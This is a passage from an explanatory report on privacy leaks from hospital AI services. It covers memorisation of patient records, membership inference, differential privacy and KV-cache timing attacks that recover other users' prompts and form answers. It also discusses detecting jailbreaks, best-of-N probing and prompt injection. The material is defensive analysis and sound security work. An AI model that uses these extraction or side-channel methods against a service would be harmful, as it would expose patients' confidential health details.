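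The result for clinical notes is weaker evidence about memorisation than it looks. The notes came from MIMIC-IV, a research collection open only to approved users, so OpenAI may never have trained its models on them. Participants apparently pasted notes into the conversation, and the tool then reformatted them or refused to fill in redacted parts. These exercises mainly test how the tool handles text in its context. In the closest thing to a memorisation test, participants deleted a patient's vital signs and asked the tool to restore them, and it produced plausible values that didn't match the originals.

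Dana-Farber responded by adding an instruction against copyright infringement to the tool's system prompt, which Wen and colleagues describe as only a first step.

### Models trained on hospital records

The most direct clinical evidence comes from Yale, where Li and colleagues fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, a general Llama model and the medical model Med-Llama-3, to suggest diagnoses. They used the records of 10,000 hospital inpatients and deliberately left the identifying details in. They then gave each model the start of a record and counted how often it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens (roughly 20 words) of the rest.

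| Tokens of the record given | Llama 3 before fine-tuning (%) | Llama 3 after (%) | Med-Llama-3 before fine-tuning (%) | Med-Llama-3 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | 2.29 | 0.00 | 4.63 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 3.89 | 0.06 | 7.53 |
| 200 | 0.69 | 17.26 | 1.03 | 22.27 |
| 300 | 4.17 | 23.82 | 5.18 | 25.88 |
| 500 | 7.24 | 28.17 | 8.82 | 30.52 |

The other columns need to be compared with those for the models before fine-tuning. Given 500 tokens, Med-Llama-3 matched 8.8% of records before training on any of them, probably because hospital notes use standard wording and are repetitive. Fine-tuning raised the match rate by 21.2 percentage points at 200 tokens and 21.7 at 500. Most of the increase between 200 and 500 tokens is therefore text that the model could have supplied without fine-tuning.

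A 30-token match also does not mean that the model disclosed a patient's private information. The researchers therefore searched 10,000 answers from the fine-tuned Llama model for identifying details and checked each one against the patient's notes. They found 3,192, of which 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. The name they give as an example belongs to a doctor who signed a report, so the 901 names are not necessarily those of patients. The check confirmed that the details were correct, but a model can guess some ages or copy them from its input. The study therefore shows that the model outputs real identifying details, but not how many of them it had memorised.

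The researchers used ordinary prompts and didn't look for the worst case. An attacker who samples repeatedly or searches for better prompts could recover more.

Szep and colleagues in Munich applied a stricter test. They gave the model the 50 tokens immediately before a name in a discharge summary and counted only the right name in the right place. The small Llama model got one name right before fine-tuning and one after. When the testers also supplied the first letter of the name, it gave 25 correct answers before fine-tuning and 91 after, but each total included just 15 distinct names. The 91 was unusually high, as the average over repeated training runs was 45.6.

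Another count included any name that appeared anywhere in the hospital's documents. By that measure, the original model produced 719 different names without having trained on those documents, presumably because many of the names are common. Fine-tuning raised the count to 1,334, so a vendor that reported only the second figure would greatly overstate the leak.

Fine-tuning sometimes reduced the number of correct answers. With the first letter given, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced 83 correct answers before fine-tuning and 48 after, and Google's Gemma 3 12B went from 90 to 70. Larger models are better at guessing names before fine-tuning, and training on discharge summaries may make them guess less. The Munich task was to write follow-up plans, which contain no names, so it didn't require the model to learn them. A scribe trained to write complete letters might learn names.

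### Exam questions, stock phrases and patients

Studies often report a single memorisation rate that combines kinds of text whose disclosure has very different consequences. Some of this text comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions. The Yale researchers tested models on questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with an answer option removed. After fine-tuning on MedQA, Med-Llama-3 reproduced the missing option in 15.0% of cases, compared with 6.5% for the general Llama model. Memorising exam questions harms no patient, but it means that a hospital shouldn't rely on a model's exam score if the vendor trained it on the same questions.

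If a model reproduces a rare phrase, such as a book's dedication or the title of a case report, that is good evidence that it was trained on a particular document. But reproducing a published title discloses nothing that the journal hasn't already made public. Stock phrases, such as disclaimers, are even less informative.

Memorised text is harmful when it contains facts about a patient, even without a name. The Yale researchers read 200 of their model's answers that overlapped noticeably with the original records. They found 98 sensitive details that the usual definitions of identifying information don't cover, including 19 mentions of alcohol or drug use and 34 details about relatives. "The daughter provided the medical history" reveals little by itself, but combined with a rare treatment and the name of a hospital, it may identify the patient.

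A model may produce a correct fact about a patient through medical reasoning instead of memory. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) uses tuberculosis as an example. A model should suggest it for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and a sore knee merely because the training data recorded that patient's tuberculosis.

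To distinguish memorisation of a patient from a general pattern, they change an identifying detail and ask the model again. They varied the patient's age in two cases where their model had correctly predicted hepatitis C and alcohol abuse. The model made the same prediction for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. They would have treated the prediction as memorisation of that patient if a small change in age had made it disappear.

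### What the attacker already holds

Tonekaboni and colleagues also measured how the risk depends on what the attacker knows. They tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV's diagnosis, drug and laboratory codes instead of written notes. For each patient, they removed the codes directly related to a sensitive condition, gave the model some of what remained, and generated many possible continuations. They flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of them.

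The model flagged nobody when given only the patient's age, 63 cases across infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness when given the first ten codes of the record, and 387 when given the first 50. With 50 codes, 41% to 72% of the flags were correct, depending on the type of condition, compared with the about 5% to 7% of patients who had each type. But the model flagged only 2% to 11% of the patients who had a given type. Some of the correct flags were ordinary medical inference, as when a very low count of one type of immune cell led the model to predict HIV.

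An attacker with no patient details to use as a prompt can only let the model generate output and sort through the results, as Carlini and colleagues did, and can't choose whose details come out. Without any prompt, EHRMamba2 mostly generated common codes and too few rare ones. Its most accurate continuations were largely routine laboratory tests, most often with normal results. The attacker may still find embarrassing facts about someone, but finding Mr Hale's would require a way to steer the model to his details.

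The people who can do that already know something about him. A relative, a former employee of the hospital or an insurer might have one page of his record and want the next. The Yale figures apply to them, and the attack works best for someone who already has 500 tokens of the record, which is more than a page. Knowing a hospital's letter template is an intermediate case. The template supplies a realistic prefix without naming anyone, but the Munich model rarely memorised names in headers, where a template would be most useful.

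### Testing whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tests whether the target model was trained on it. A model tends to assign higher probability to text from its training data, but it also assigns high probability to any plain sentence. A good attack therefore compares the result with that of a reference model that was not trained on the record. If the target model assigns the text a much higher probability than the reference model does, the attacker concludes that the record was in the target's training data.

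Researchers usually report the success of such attacks as an AUC, the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen record from the training data higher than a randomly chosen record from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.0.

Membership inference often performs close to chance on the enormous collections used to train general models. Each document is a tiny part of the whole, and the model may have been trained on it only once, so it leaves little trace. Documents outside the collection may also share passages with documents inside it, which makes the two harder to tell apart. A strong attack needs many reference models trained on similar data, which takes a great deal of computation. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran such an attack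 on models of up to 1 billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

Fine-tuning helps the attacker because the dataset is small, the model goes through it several times, and the attacker can use the original model as a reference if they can obtain it. Savine fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 short reports of drug side effects, averaging 36 tokens each, and obtained AUCs of 0.68 to 0.83, depending on which parts of the model the fine-tuning changed. The parts that led to the most memorisation were also, according to earlier research, among those that contribute most to performance, so a vendor can't leave them unchanged without risking a weaker model. The reports came from published literature, and clinical notes might give different results.

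Savine's attack uses the model's probabilities. Many hosted services return only text, but this offers limited protection. According to *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), existing text-only attacks had little effect on general training data but were highly effective on fine-tuning data. The paper's own text-only method performed about as well as probability-based attacks on five openly available general models.

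Attacks on medical training data don't always succeed. Tonekaboni and colleagues tried membership inference on EHRMamba2 with up to 1,024 tokens of each patient's record, and the scores for patients in the training data didn't differ significantly from the scores for patients outside it.

Training on a small patient group makes an attack more likely to succeed and more harmful if it does. If Corvane fine-tuned a model on notes from Eastgate's HIV clinic, an attacker could learn Mr Hale's diagnosis by showing that one of his notes was in the training data, even if that note covered only his kidney function. If the model were trained on notes from every Eastgate patient, the same attack would reveal only that he had been a patient there.

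### Keeping patient details out of the weights

A vendor that never trains on patient records cannot leak them from its model's weights. Whether a customer can enforce a promise not to train on them depends on the contract. Forgoing this training also reduces diagnostic accuracy. In the Yale study, fine-tuning on hospital records raised the share of cases in which the general Llama model's first diagnosis was right from 48.6% to 54.8%. In nephrology, Dr Lind's specialty, the gain was 12.6 percentage points. Other methods, such as retrieving relevant records when a clinician asks a question, may provide some of that benefit. Retrieval keeps the records outside the weights, where permission checks apply and Corvane can delete them.

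Later training doesn't reliably remove what a model memorised earlier. Li and colleagues compared what Meditron had memorised from its guideline library before and after they fine-tuned it on exam questions. Of the passages that either version reproduced when given long prefixes, 87% were reproduced by both. A buyer should therefore ask about the data behind every stage of a model's training, including any that another company carried out.

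De-identification removes names, dates and similar details before training, and no jailbreak can extract a name that wasn't in the training data. But the software that finds these details makes mistakes. In the 200 answers that the Yale team read closely, it had missed 30 identifying details, though 23 of them were only the patient's sex. The 98 other sensitive details are the more serious problem, because a tool that looks for names and dates isn't designed to find them.

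A model can memorise the text that remains in a patient record after de-identification. Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained on de-identified hospital notes, reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens from 15.3% of them, compared with 0.1% for a smaller general model. De-identification reduces the harm from a leak but not its likelihood, and it gives the least protection to people with unusual histories. Tonekaboni and colleagues highlight patients with a diagnosis that occurs only once in the data, and those over 85, who make up about 5% of MIMIC.

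Deduplication, which removes repeated documents or passages, should reduce memorisation of disclaimers and similar text. Li and colleagues recommend it for that purpose but didn't test it. It will probably do less to protect patients. Software that looks for exact copies will miss a paragraph that a doctor has copied from last month's note and edited. A patient who has been in hospital ten times will also have ten genuine records that share many facts. And if the Munich result on repetition holds elsewhere, names that occur only a few times can still leak.

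An output filter works after training, so it can protect a model that already contains patient data. It could compare each answer with the training records and block long matches, but it would miss an answer that rearranges the words, like the one about nimesulide. The vendor would also have to keep a searchable copy of the records for this, which someone could steal. Safeguards can also fail. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, all four companies had them in place, but three of the models still output most of a book.

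### Differential privacy

The defences described so far depend on recognising sensitive text. Differential privacy instead limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Let D₁ and D₂ be two sets of training data that are identical except that one contains Mr Hale's record and the other doesn't. Let M be the training process, which includes some randomness, and let S be any set of possible results. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S:

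Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

Including Mr Hale's record can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times what it would be without the record, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The allowance δ represents a small probability that the protection fails, so vendors should set it far below one divided by the number of records.

The definition puts a limit on every membership attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. Take S to be all the trained models for which an attacker's test would conclude that Mr Hale's record was in the data. If the record wasn't there, that conclusion is a false positive. If it was, it is a true positive. The inequality then becomes:

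true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the true-positive rate is at most 2.718 × 1%, or 2.7%. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the data. The test wrongly flags about 99 of the 9,900 others and correctly flags, on average, fewer than three of the 100, so the resulting list would be of little use to the attacker.

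With ε = 8, the factor e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula allows a true-positive rate of 2,981%, which is no limit. Exchanging D₁ and D₂ in the definition gives a second limit of 99.97%. A vendor that advertises differential privacy with ε = 8 has therefore promised almost nothing about the worst case, although the actual protection may be much better than promised.

To train this way, software calculates separately how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the total before updating the model. The size limit keeps any one example from having much influence, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Both steps also remove some of what the model should learn.

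Szep and colleagues measured that loss of performance on three tasks, using the small Llama model with ε = 6 and δ = 0.00001. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and measure accuracy for the financial documents, correct extraction of data for the pathology reports, and similarity to the doctors' own text for the follow-up plans. The last two columns show how many names the attacker recovered correctly when given the 50 preceding tokens.

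| Task | Score without differential privacy | Score with it | Names without it | Names with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying synthetic financial documents | 87.2 | 74.8 | 3,601 | 3,563 |
| Extracting data from pathology reports | 86.2 | 55.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing follow-up plans from discharge summaries | 71.5 | 69.9 | 1 | 0 |

The pathology model lost 31 points, although this attack couldn't extract the names that the noise was meant to protect. Its dataset had only 2,553 reports, and noise does more damage when there are few examples to average it out. The financial model lost 12 points and produced almost as many names as before. Most of those names can't have come from fine-tuning, since the model produced 3,402 of them before it was fine-tuned.

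Differential privacy gave its best result on the discharge summaries. Over repeated training runs, it lowered the average score from 71.9 to 70.1. When the attacker also had the first letter of each name, the average number of correct answers fell from 45.6 to 27.3. The guarantee at ε = 6 would still allow a true-positive rate of more than 99%, so it doesn't explain this fall. The fall is an observed effect of the noise on one model, and it did not appear in the 8-billion-parameter version, which produced 48 correct answers without differential privacy and 50 with it.

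A different method worked much better for that larger model. After fine-tuning, the researchers used pairs of passages, one with the names masked and one with them intact, to train the model to prefer the masked version. It then produced only three correct names, while its score fell from 73.9 to 70.1. This method offers no mathematical guarantee. It teaches the model a preference, much as refusal training does, so the names may still be in the weights, where a better attack could find them.

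A buyer who is offered a value of ε should also ask whether it covers each document or each patient. The Munich researchers applied it to each document because their data didn't show which documents belonged to the same patient. If Mr Hale has eight letters in the training data and ε is 1 for each letter, the factors multiply, and the guarantee for him as a person weakens to ε = 8.

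## Leaks between customers through shared caches and timing

Fenwick could learn something about Eastgate's patients even if Corvane kept patient notes out of its training data and filtered every search correctly. The two hospitals share the memory that holds the KV cache, so how quickly one gets an answer can depend on what the other has just sent.

### Why a fast answer can reveal someone else's text

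The first token of an answer arrives sooner when the KV cache already holds the results for the opening of the request. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured this effect on a data-centre processor running a model with 7 billion parameters. With 2,119 tokens of repeated opening text, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cached results and 32.8 milliseconds with them. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds, a smaller gap because the cache saved less work.

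The server finds cache entries by a key that it computes from the text. vLLM, a widely used serving program, splits the text into blocks, of 16 tokens by default, and computes each block's key from that block and the previous block's key. Two requests therefore have the same keys up to the first block in which they differ. The leak occurs because the key does not depend on who sent the text. Fenwick's request can match an entry that Eastgate's request created, and a Fenwick user may notice the match because the answer comes quickly.

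Most such matches are harmless, because a match requires identical text from the first token. A match on Corvane's two common pages shows only that someone has used the service recently. The local policy paragraph that follows differs between the hospitals, and a Fenwick user can't remove Fenwick's version. Nothing after it, including the patient's chart, can therefore match a request from Eastgate. Addagada points out that any text near the start that differs between customers has this effect. Corvane would lose the protection if it moved the local policy to the end of the context, or if both hospitals used the same policy.

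Standard forms carry the greatest risk. Suppose Corvane also sells both hospitals an intake form whose text is identical except for the patient's name, age, diagnosis and symptoms. A Fenwick user then knows everything but the answers. If a guess at the answers gets an unusually fast reply, someone else has probably just entered the same answers. When only one answer in the block is unknown, a single request can test a guess, though timing noise may make the result unreliable. Free text is much harder to guess, because a block of 16 unknown tokens has about 10⁸³ possible versions with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens.

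### Recovering text in laboratory tests

Several research groups have combined many guesses to recover longer text from test servers. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the computer security conference NDSS, describes one such attack, called PROMPTPEEK. It mainly targets SGLang, serving software that can prioritize requests with a longer cached match. The attacker can therefore tell which guess matched best from the order in which the server answers. The attacker has only an ordinary user's access but knows how the server schedules requests and clears its cache.

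Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, used response times, so their attack doesn't depend on that queueing rule. They first measured how cached text changed a local server's speed, then recovered system prompts from it one token at a time. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *InputSnatch*, attacked a simulated medical consultation form with six fields, including age, disease history and symptoms.

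| Study | What the attacker knew about the text | Test system | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The form but not the answers | Llama 2 13B on one processor | 60 to find sex, age, weight and height | 99% of inputs recovered, fully or partly |
| Wu and colleagues | Nothing | The same | 148 to 306 per token across their tests | 95% success |
| Song and colleagues | Nothing | A local server with a stable connection | 111 per token | 89% recovery accuracy |
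| Zheng and colleagues | The form and typical answers | Llama 2 70B on eight processors | About 1,090 to 2,250 per form | At best 62% of disease entries and 12.5% of whole forms |

The range of 148 to 306 comes from a summary by Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*. The success rates in the table can't be used to rank the attacks because they measure different things. Wu and colleagues included partial recoveries in their 99%, whereas Zheng and colleagues counted only exact matches.

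At 111 requests per token, recovering a 500-token letter would take about 56,000 requests. An attacker sending 5,000 requests a minute, the limit Zheng and colleagues assumed, would need 11 minutes. At ten requests a minute, which might suit a clinician's account, it would take almost four days, and the cache entry would probably be gone by then. A rate limit therefore helps stop attackers from recovering whole letters, but helps much less against someone who wants to test for one diagnosis.

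Zheng and colleagues' results are the most relevant to health care. Their attacker learned likely answers from a public collection of patients' conversations with doctors, and had five minutes for each form. Random guesses based on that collection recovered 45.5% of the disease entries, while the best method recovered 62%, so much of the success seems to come from knowing which diseases are common. Some of the test forms came from the same collection, which made them easier to guess than forms from an unfamiliar clinic. The best result for symptoms was only 13.5%. Without limits on time, memory or requests, the best method recovered 49% of whole forms but needed an average of about 503,000 attempts.

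The attack could not link the recovered answers to a person, which Zheng and colleagues consider a serious limitation, but their form had no field for a name. On Corvane's invented intake form, the name comes before the diagnosis, so a Fenwick employee who suspected that a neighbour had HIV could include the neighbour's name in the guess. A match would suggest that the neighbour had just been a patient somewhere and had been diagnosed with HIV.

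### Why other traffic makes the signal less reliable

A server with many users may answer slowly because requests are queued, even when the cache holds the text. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured this by adding artificial traffic to a live vLLM server that already had real users, then testing how well response times distinguished cached text from new text. The results are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

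With no added traffic, the AUC was 0.650. It fell to 0.531 when added requests overlapped with about 61% of the measurement time, then rose to 0.574 when they overlapped with nearly all of it. Abu Bakar suggests that a constantly busy server may behave more predictably than one that keeps switching between busy and idle. The signal was weak even without added traffic, whereas Song and colleagues distinguished cached from uncached tokens with 99% accuracy on their local system.

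An attacker can repeat a test and take the majority result. Abu Bakar calculates that nine attempts would give the right answer 89.5% of the time without added traffic, but only 56.2% at the worst level of load. The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but the attacker's first attempt can put the guessed text into the cache, so later attempts may be fast even if no one else has sent that text. Song and colleagues avoided this by clearing the cache between attempts, which requires more requests.

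Abu Bakar is the only author of this preprint, and all the main experiments used one small model on one type of processor. The fall in reliability appeared again on a two-processor vLLM system, but two tests with SGLang were inconclusive. Abu Bakar also warns against treating traffic as a defence, because traffic varies. A hospital service is likely to be quieter at night, when an attacker could try again.

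### What audits found at commercial providers

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One test account sent a long string of random letters, and another sent a string that began the same way. The researchers compared the second account's response times with the times for entirely new strings. They counted a difference as evidence of caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

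The researchers detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), one customer's text could speed up another customer's request. At OpenAI, this affected an embedding model. The chat models tested from OpenAI and Anthropic shared cached text only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, and OpenAI fixed the embedding service before the paper appeared.

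A provider could be caching text even when tests detected no caching. DeepSeek's service reported that it was using cached text, but its response times showed no measurable difference. Gu and colleagues also tried to recover whole prompts but failed, because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token and a single wrong guess prevents every later match. They expected known forms with blanks for personal information to be easier targets.

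A provider that separates its customers can still mix two hospitals' patient data if both hospitals use the same reseller. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. None of the three shared cached text between two test customers with separate accounts. Fahey then sent the same kinds of request through OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models. OpenRouter used its own account with each provider, so the provider treated all OpenRouter's customers as one organisation.

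At all three providers, requests from one OpenRouter customer matched text cached from another customer's requests. On Groq, this happened in all the tests that reported a count of cached tokens. On Fireworks, response times revealed the matches. On OpenAI, 4.8% of requests matched another customer's text, below Fahey's 50% threshold for a positive result, but those matches are hard to explain by chance because the text was random. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider accounts through OpenRouter.

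Groq and OpenAI revealed matches by reporting how many tokens had come from the cache. An attacker who can see that number doesn't need to measure response times, so a busy server gives no protection. A clinical vendor should therefore not send this number to users.

The same weakness could affect a scribe company that buys its model from OpenAI and serves every hospital through one account, because OpenAI's separation of organisations would not separate the hospitals. Song and colleagues demonstrated a related problem on a document-summary service built on a commercial model, where one user could infer which documents another had processed. An attack would be harder on a scribe than on OpenRouter because a scribe's users have less control over the text.

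All three providers that Fahey tested documented separation between organisations in late 2025. DeepSeek documented separation between users in 2024. These policies can change, so a hospital should ask for the current one, and whether the clinical vendor gives each hospital its own account or cache. OpenAI lets developers attach a label that influences which server handles a request. This reduces sharing but doesn't guarantee separation, because Fahey notes that two labels can still lead to the same server.

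### Separate cache keys for Eastgate and Fenwick

Corvane runs its own model, so it can change how the server computes cache keys. It can start each tenant's keys from a different secret value. Let K be a secret that only Corvane's servers hold, and let H be a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number in such a way that two different texts almost never produce the same one. HMAC is a hash that also requires a secret. For Eastgate, the server computes:

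s = HMAC(K, Eastgate)

key₁ = H(s, block₁)

key₂ = H(key₁, block₂), and so on for later blocks

Fenwick and Eastgate have different values of s, so their first keys differ even when the text is the same. Each later key depends on the one before it, so those differ too. Fenwick's guess at an Eastgate patient's diagnosis now gets the same slow response whether it is right or wrong.

The table shows whether a request gets a faster answer when it begins with the same text as one Dr Lind has just sent.

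| Who sends the matching text | No secret | One secret per hospital | One secret per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Lind herself | Faster | Faster | Faster |
| A colleague at Eastgate | Faster | Faster | No faster |
| A user at Fenwick | Faster | No faster | No faster |

If an Eastgate employee is also a patient there, a secret for each hospital doesn't stop colleagues without access to the chart from testing guesses against the cache. A secret for each user does. A hospital that can't get secrets for each user could ask for separate caches for its most sensitive departments, much as Gu and colleagues suggest that companies create separate organisations for different groups of employees.

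vLLM already has a setting for adding such a secret, and Addagada measured the extra computation at about 1.3 microseconds per request. The evidence that it works is mostly mathematical. Addagada is the sole author of the preprint and tested the defence only in a simulation, in which the success rate of attacks fell from 100% to 0%. The preprint acknowledges that both figures follow from how the simulation works. The simulated version of PROMPTPEEK also compares patterns of response times, whereas the attack that Wu and colleagues published uses the order of answers.

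The argument for the defence is still sound, because a request can't match an entry whose key it can't reproduce. But the defence depends on Corvane having attached the right tenant label at login. If the software labels a Fenwick request as Eastgate's, the server will use Eastgate's secret.

### What separation costs

Separate caches make the server process the same text more than once. Chu and colleagues found that, compared with a global cache, giving each user a separate cache delayed the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion. A doctor who would have waited one second would wait at most 1.39 seconds. The vendor may notice the extra work more than the doctor does, because it also reduces how many requests each processor can handle.

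How much cache reuse a service loses by giving each user a separate cache depends on where the repeated text comes from. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep many of the benefits of caching, because different people rarely send long passages that begin identically. In one collection of long conversations that Chu and colleagues examined, 31.5% of cached material was reusable within a user's own requests and 9.5% between users. In a collection of standard tasks, 0% was reusable within a user's own requests and 63.1% between users. Corvane resembles the standard tasks in that every request at both hospitals repeats the same two pages.

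Corvane could avoid much of this slowdown by sharing the cache entries for those two pages and adding the hospital's secret only where the local policy begins. Addagada estimates that this would keep 93% of the time saved by a global cache for a request with 2,000 common tokens and 119 private ones. With 1,500 common tokens, the estimate falls to 63%. Addagada extrapolated both figures from other measurements, and current serving software has no setting for where the secret begins. The common pages contain nothing about patients, so sharing their entries would reveal little beyond recent use of the service. But an attacker who could send text without Corvane's usual opening could still test guesses at the system prompt.

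Selective sharing systems try to identify safe text automatically. In Chu and colleagues' SafeKV, every new cache entry starts as private. Pattern rules and then language models check it for sensitive content, and it becomes available to other users only after it passes. SafeKV also monitors for unusual reuse and can make an entry private again. Chu and colleagues report up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches.

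This approach addresses the right risk but may miss clinical text. Chu and colleagues list identity documents, bank accounts and device numbers among their categories of user data, but not diagnoses or medication. A rare diagnosis with no name attached could therefore pass the check, just as it can survive de-identification. It would be simpler for Corvane to treat everything after the common pages as private.

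The server can also set a minimum match length, so that it reuses text only in larger pieces. Song and colleagues suggest a minimum of two, three or four tokens. They found that an attack then needs more requests but is no less accurate, because a longer match also saves more time. Services that cache text in blocks already have such a minimum. According to Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI used blocks of 128 tokens in 2024 and DeepSeek used blocks of 64.

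Larger cache blocks may protect a short form. If a patient's age, diagnosis and symptoms all fall within the same 128-token block, an attacker has to guess all of them together. Addagada argues that larger blocks don't protect forms, because an attacker who knows the form can fill in the rest of the block and guess one field, but this is true only if the block contains one unknown field. Zheng and colleagues padded the disease and symptom fields to 100 characters and used 16-token blocks, which helped their attacker test the fields separately. Larger blocks still can't prevent someone from confirming a complete set of answers that they already suspect.

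| Cache design | Whose text another user could detect | Speed or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Any customer's | Fastest |
| Global, with a minimum match length | Any customer's, with more guesses for free text | Loses the benefit of short matches |
| Selective sharing | Any customer's, if the system wrongly marks it as safe | Up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches |
| Per tenant, with common pages shared | A colleague's at the same hospital, plus use of the common pages | An estimated 63% to 93% of the time saved by a global cache |
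| Per tenant | A colleague's at the same hospital | Reuse continues within each hospital |
| Per user | Nobody else's | First token 2.3% to 38.9% later than with a global cache |

A vendor can also keep a global cache and delay fast answers to match slow ones. Gu and colleagues note that the vendor would still save computing time, but users would not get faster answers. Small random delays are less dependable because an attacker can still detect the timing difference over many attempts. Random delays can hide it only if they are nearly as long as the slowest ordinary answers. Delays also would not hide cache hits if the provider reports cached tokens.

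### Caches that match by meaning

Some services also use a semantic cache, which stores finished answers. When a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one, the software returns the old answer without running the model. This saves much more time than a KV cache does, so matches are easier to detect. In tests of GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with its default settings, Song and colleagues distinguished matches from other requests with 81.4% accuracy in one attempt and 95.4% after five.

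Zheng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could work out the meaning of cached legal questions. The attack succeeded for 43% to 100% of the questions, depending on the legal subject, and for 73% of those about medical disputes. The attacker learned only that someone had asked something similar, but this could be enough to reveal an embarrassing subject.

A semantic cache matches questions by meaning instead of by exact key, so adding a secret to the lookup key doesn't protect it. Each tenant needs its own index of questions and answers. For answers about patients, timing is a smaller concern than returning an answer about the wrong person. If Dr Lind asks why a patient's potassium has risen and a Fenwick doctor has just asked the same thing, a shared semantic cache could return the answer about Fenwick's patient. Corvane could safely share cached answers to general questions about drugs,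 but it should store an answer based on a chart only for that patient and for users who are allowed to open the chart.

Song and colleagues suggest removing private details from a question before searching for similar ones, which added about 4% to the processing required in early tests. If a chart assistant then reused answers, this could make the problem worse, because questions about two patients would look more alike without their names.

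### What encrypted replies reveal

The network observer between Eastgate and Corvane can see the size and timing of encrypted messages, but can't test guesses against the cache. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it, so the size of a message can reveal the length of the token inside. If "stop ibuprofen" were sent as two one-word messages, the observer could see that a four-letter word came before a nine-letter one. Many other pairs of words fit that pattern, but a long series of lengths leaves fewer possibilities.

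Gu and colleagues report that Weiss and colleagues partly reconstructed encrypted answers in this way in 2024. Other researchers that year used the delays between messages. Some services speed up their answers by having a small model propose several tokens at once and the main model check them. More of the proposals are right when the text is predictable, so it arrives in quicker bursts, and the timing of the messages depends partly on what the answer contains.

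Separate caches don't help against this observer, so Corvane needs a different defence. It can add filler to make every message the same size, which hides the lengths of tokens but not the delays between them. Sending the text in larger groups at fixed intervals hides more of both. Corvane could also send the whole answer at once when it is complete, leaving the observer with little more than its total size and the time it took, but Dr Lind would have to wait longer to start reading.

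None of these studies reports a confirmed theft of clinical text from a live service, through a cache or from encrypted replies. Zheng and colleagues attacked their own server with public and generated data, while Gu and colleagues, like Fahey, sent random letters to commercial services. A real theft could be hard to recognise, because an attacker who tests a cache sends requests that can look like ordinary use, and someone who only watches the network leaves no trace in Corvane's log.

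## Detecting attacks when patient data may not be kept

Corvane's usage terms forbid Fenwick users from testing guesses against Eastgate's cache, but Corvane can enforce that rule only if it detects the guesses. To detect them, it has to keep some record of past requests, which in a clinical service contain patient data.

### What each attack leaves behind

Some of the evidence of an attack is in the text of a request and its answer. The rest is information about the request: who sent it and when, how long it was, which charts the software opened, and whether it triggered a filter. Corvane can keep this information in an audit log after deleting the text. It still has to protect the log, because an entry showing that a kidney specialist opened Mr Hale's chart suggests that he has a kidney problem.

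| Attack | Likely trace | Can a log without text show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak by repeated attempts | A run of refusals, then an answer | Partly, through the number of refusals |
| Jailbreak that works at once | One ordinary-looking question | No |
| Prompt injection | A normal question, then an unexpected action or chart request | Only if the injection causes an action |
| System prompt leak | An answer in the vendor's own wording | Only if a filter checked the answer first |
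| Search for other patients' records | Rejected permission checks, charts unrelated to the user's work | Yes |
| Training-data extraction | Many requests with the same opening | Yes, if the log can match openings |
| Membership inference | A pasted clinical note | No |
| Cache timing probe | Many nearly identical requests, or a single guess | Yes for a series, no for a single guess |
| Network observation | Nothing | No |

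The log records a prompt injection under the victim's name. If Dr Lind's assistant suddenly tries to open 40 charts, Corvane should examine what the model had just read before suspecting her. The log should therefore include an identifier for every document that enters the context. If someone later finds hidden text in the outside clinic's letter, Corvane can identify every answer the letter may have affected, even if it kept none of the answers.

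Other attacks show up only when software compares many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that judges each request separately can't detect the series.

Corvane could detect requests that begin with the same text without storing any of it, because its server already computes a cache key for each block. A user who submits the same intake form 60 times with a different diagnosis each time produces 60 series of keys that match until the block with the diagnosis. But anyone with the secret used to compute the keys could work out the key for a suspected diagnosis and look for it in the log, so Corvane should delete the keys after a short time.

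### What OpenAI keeps

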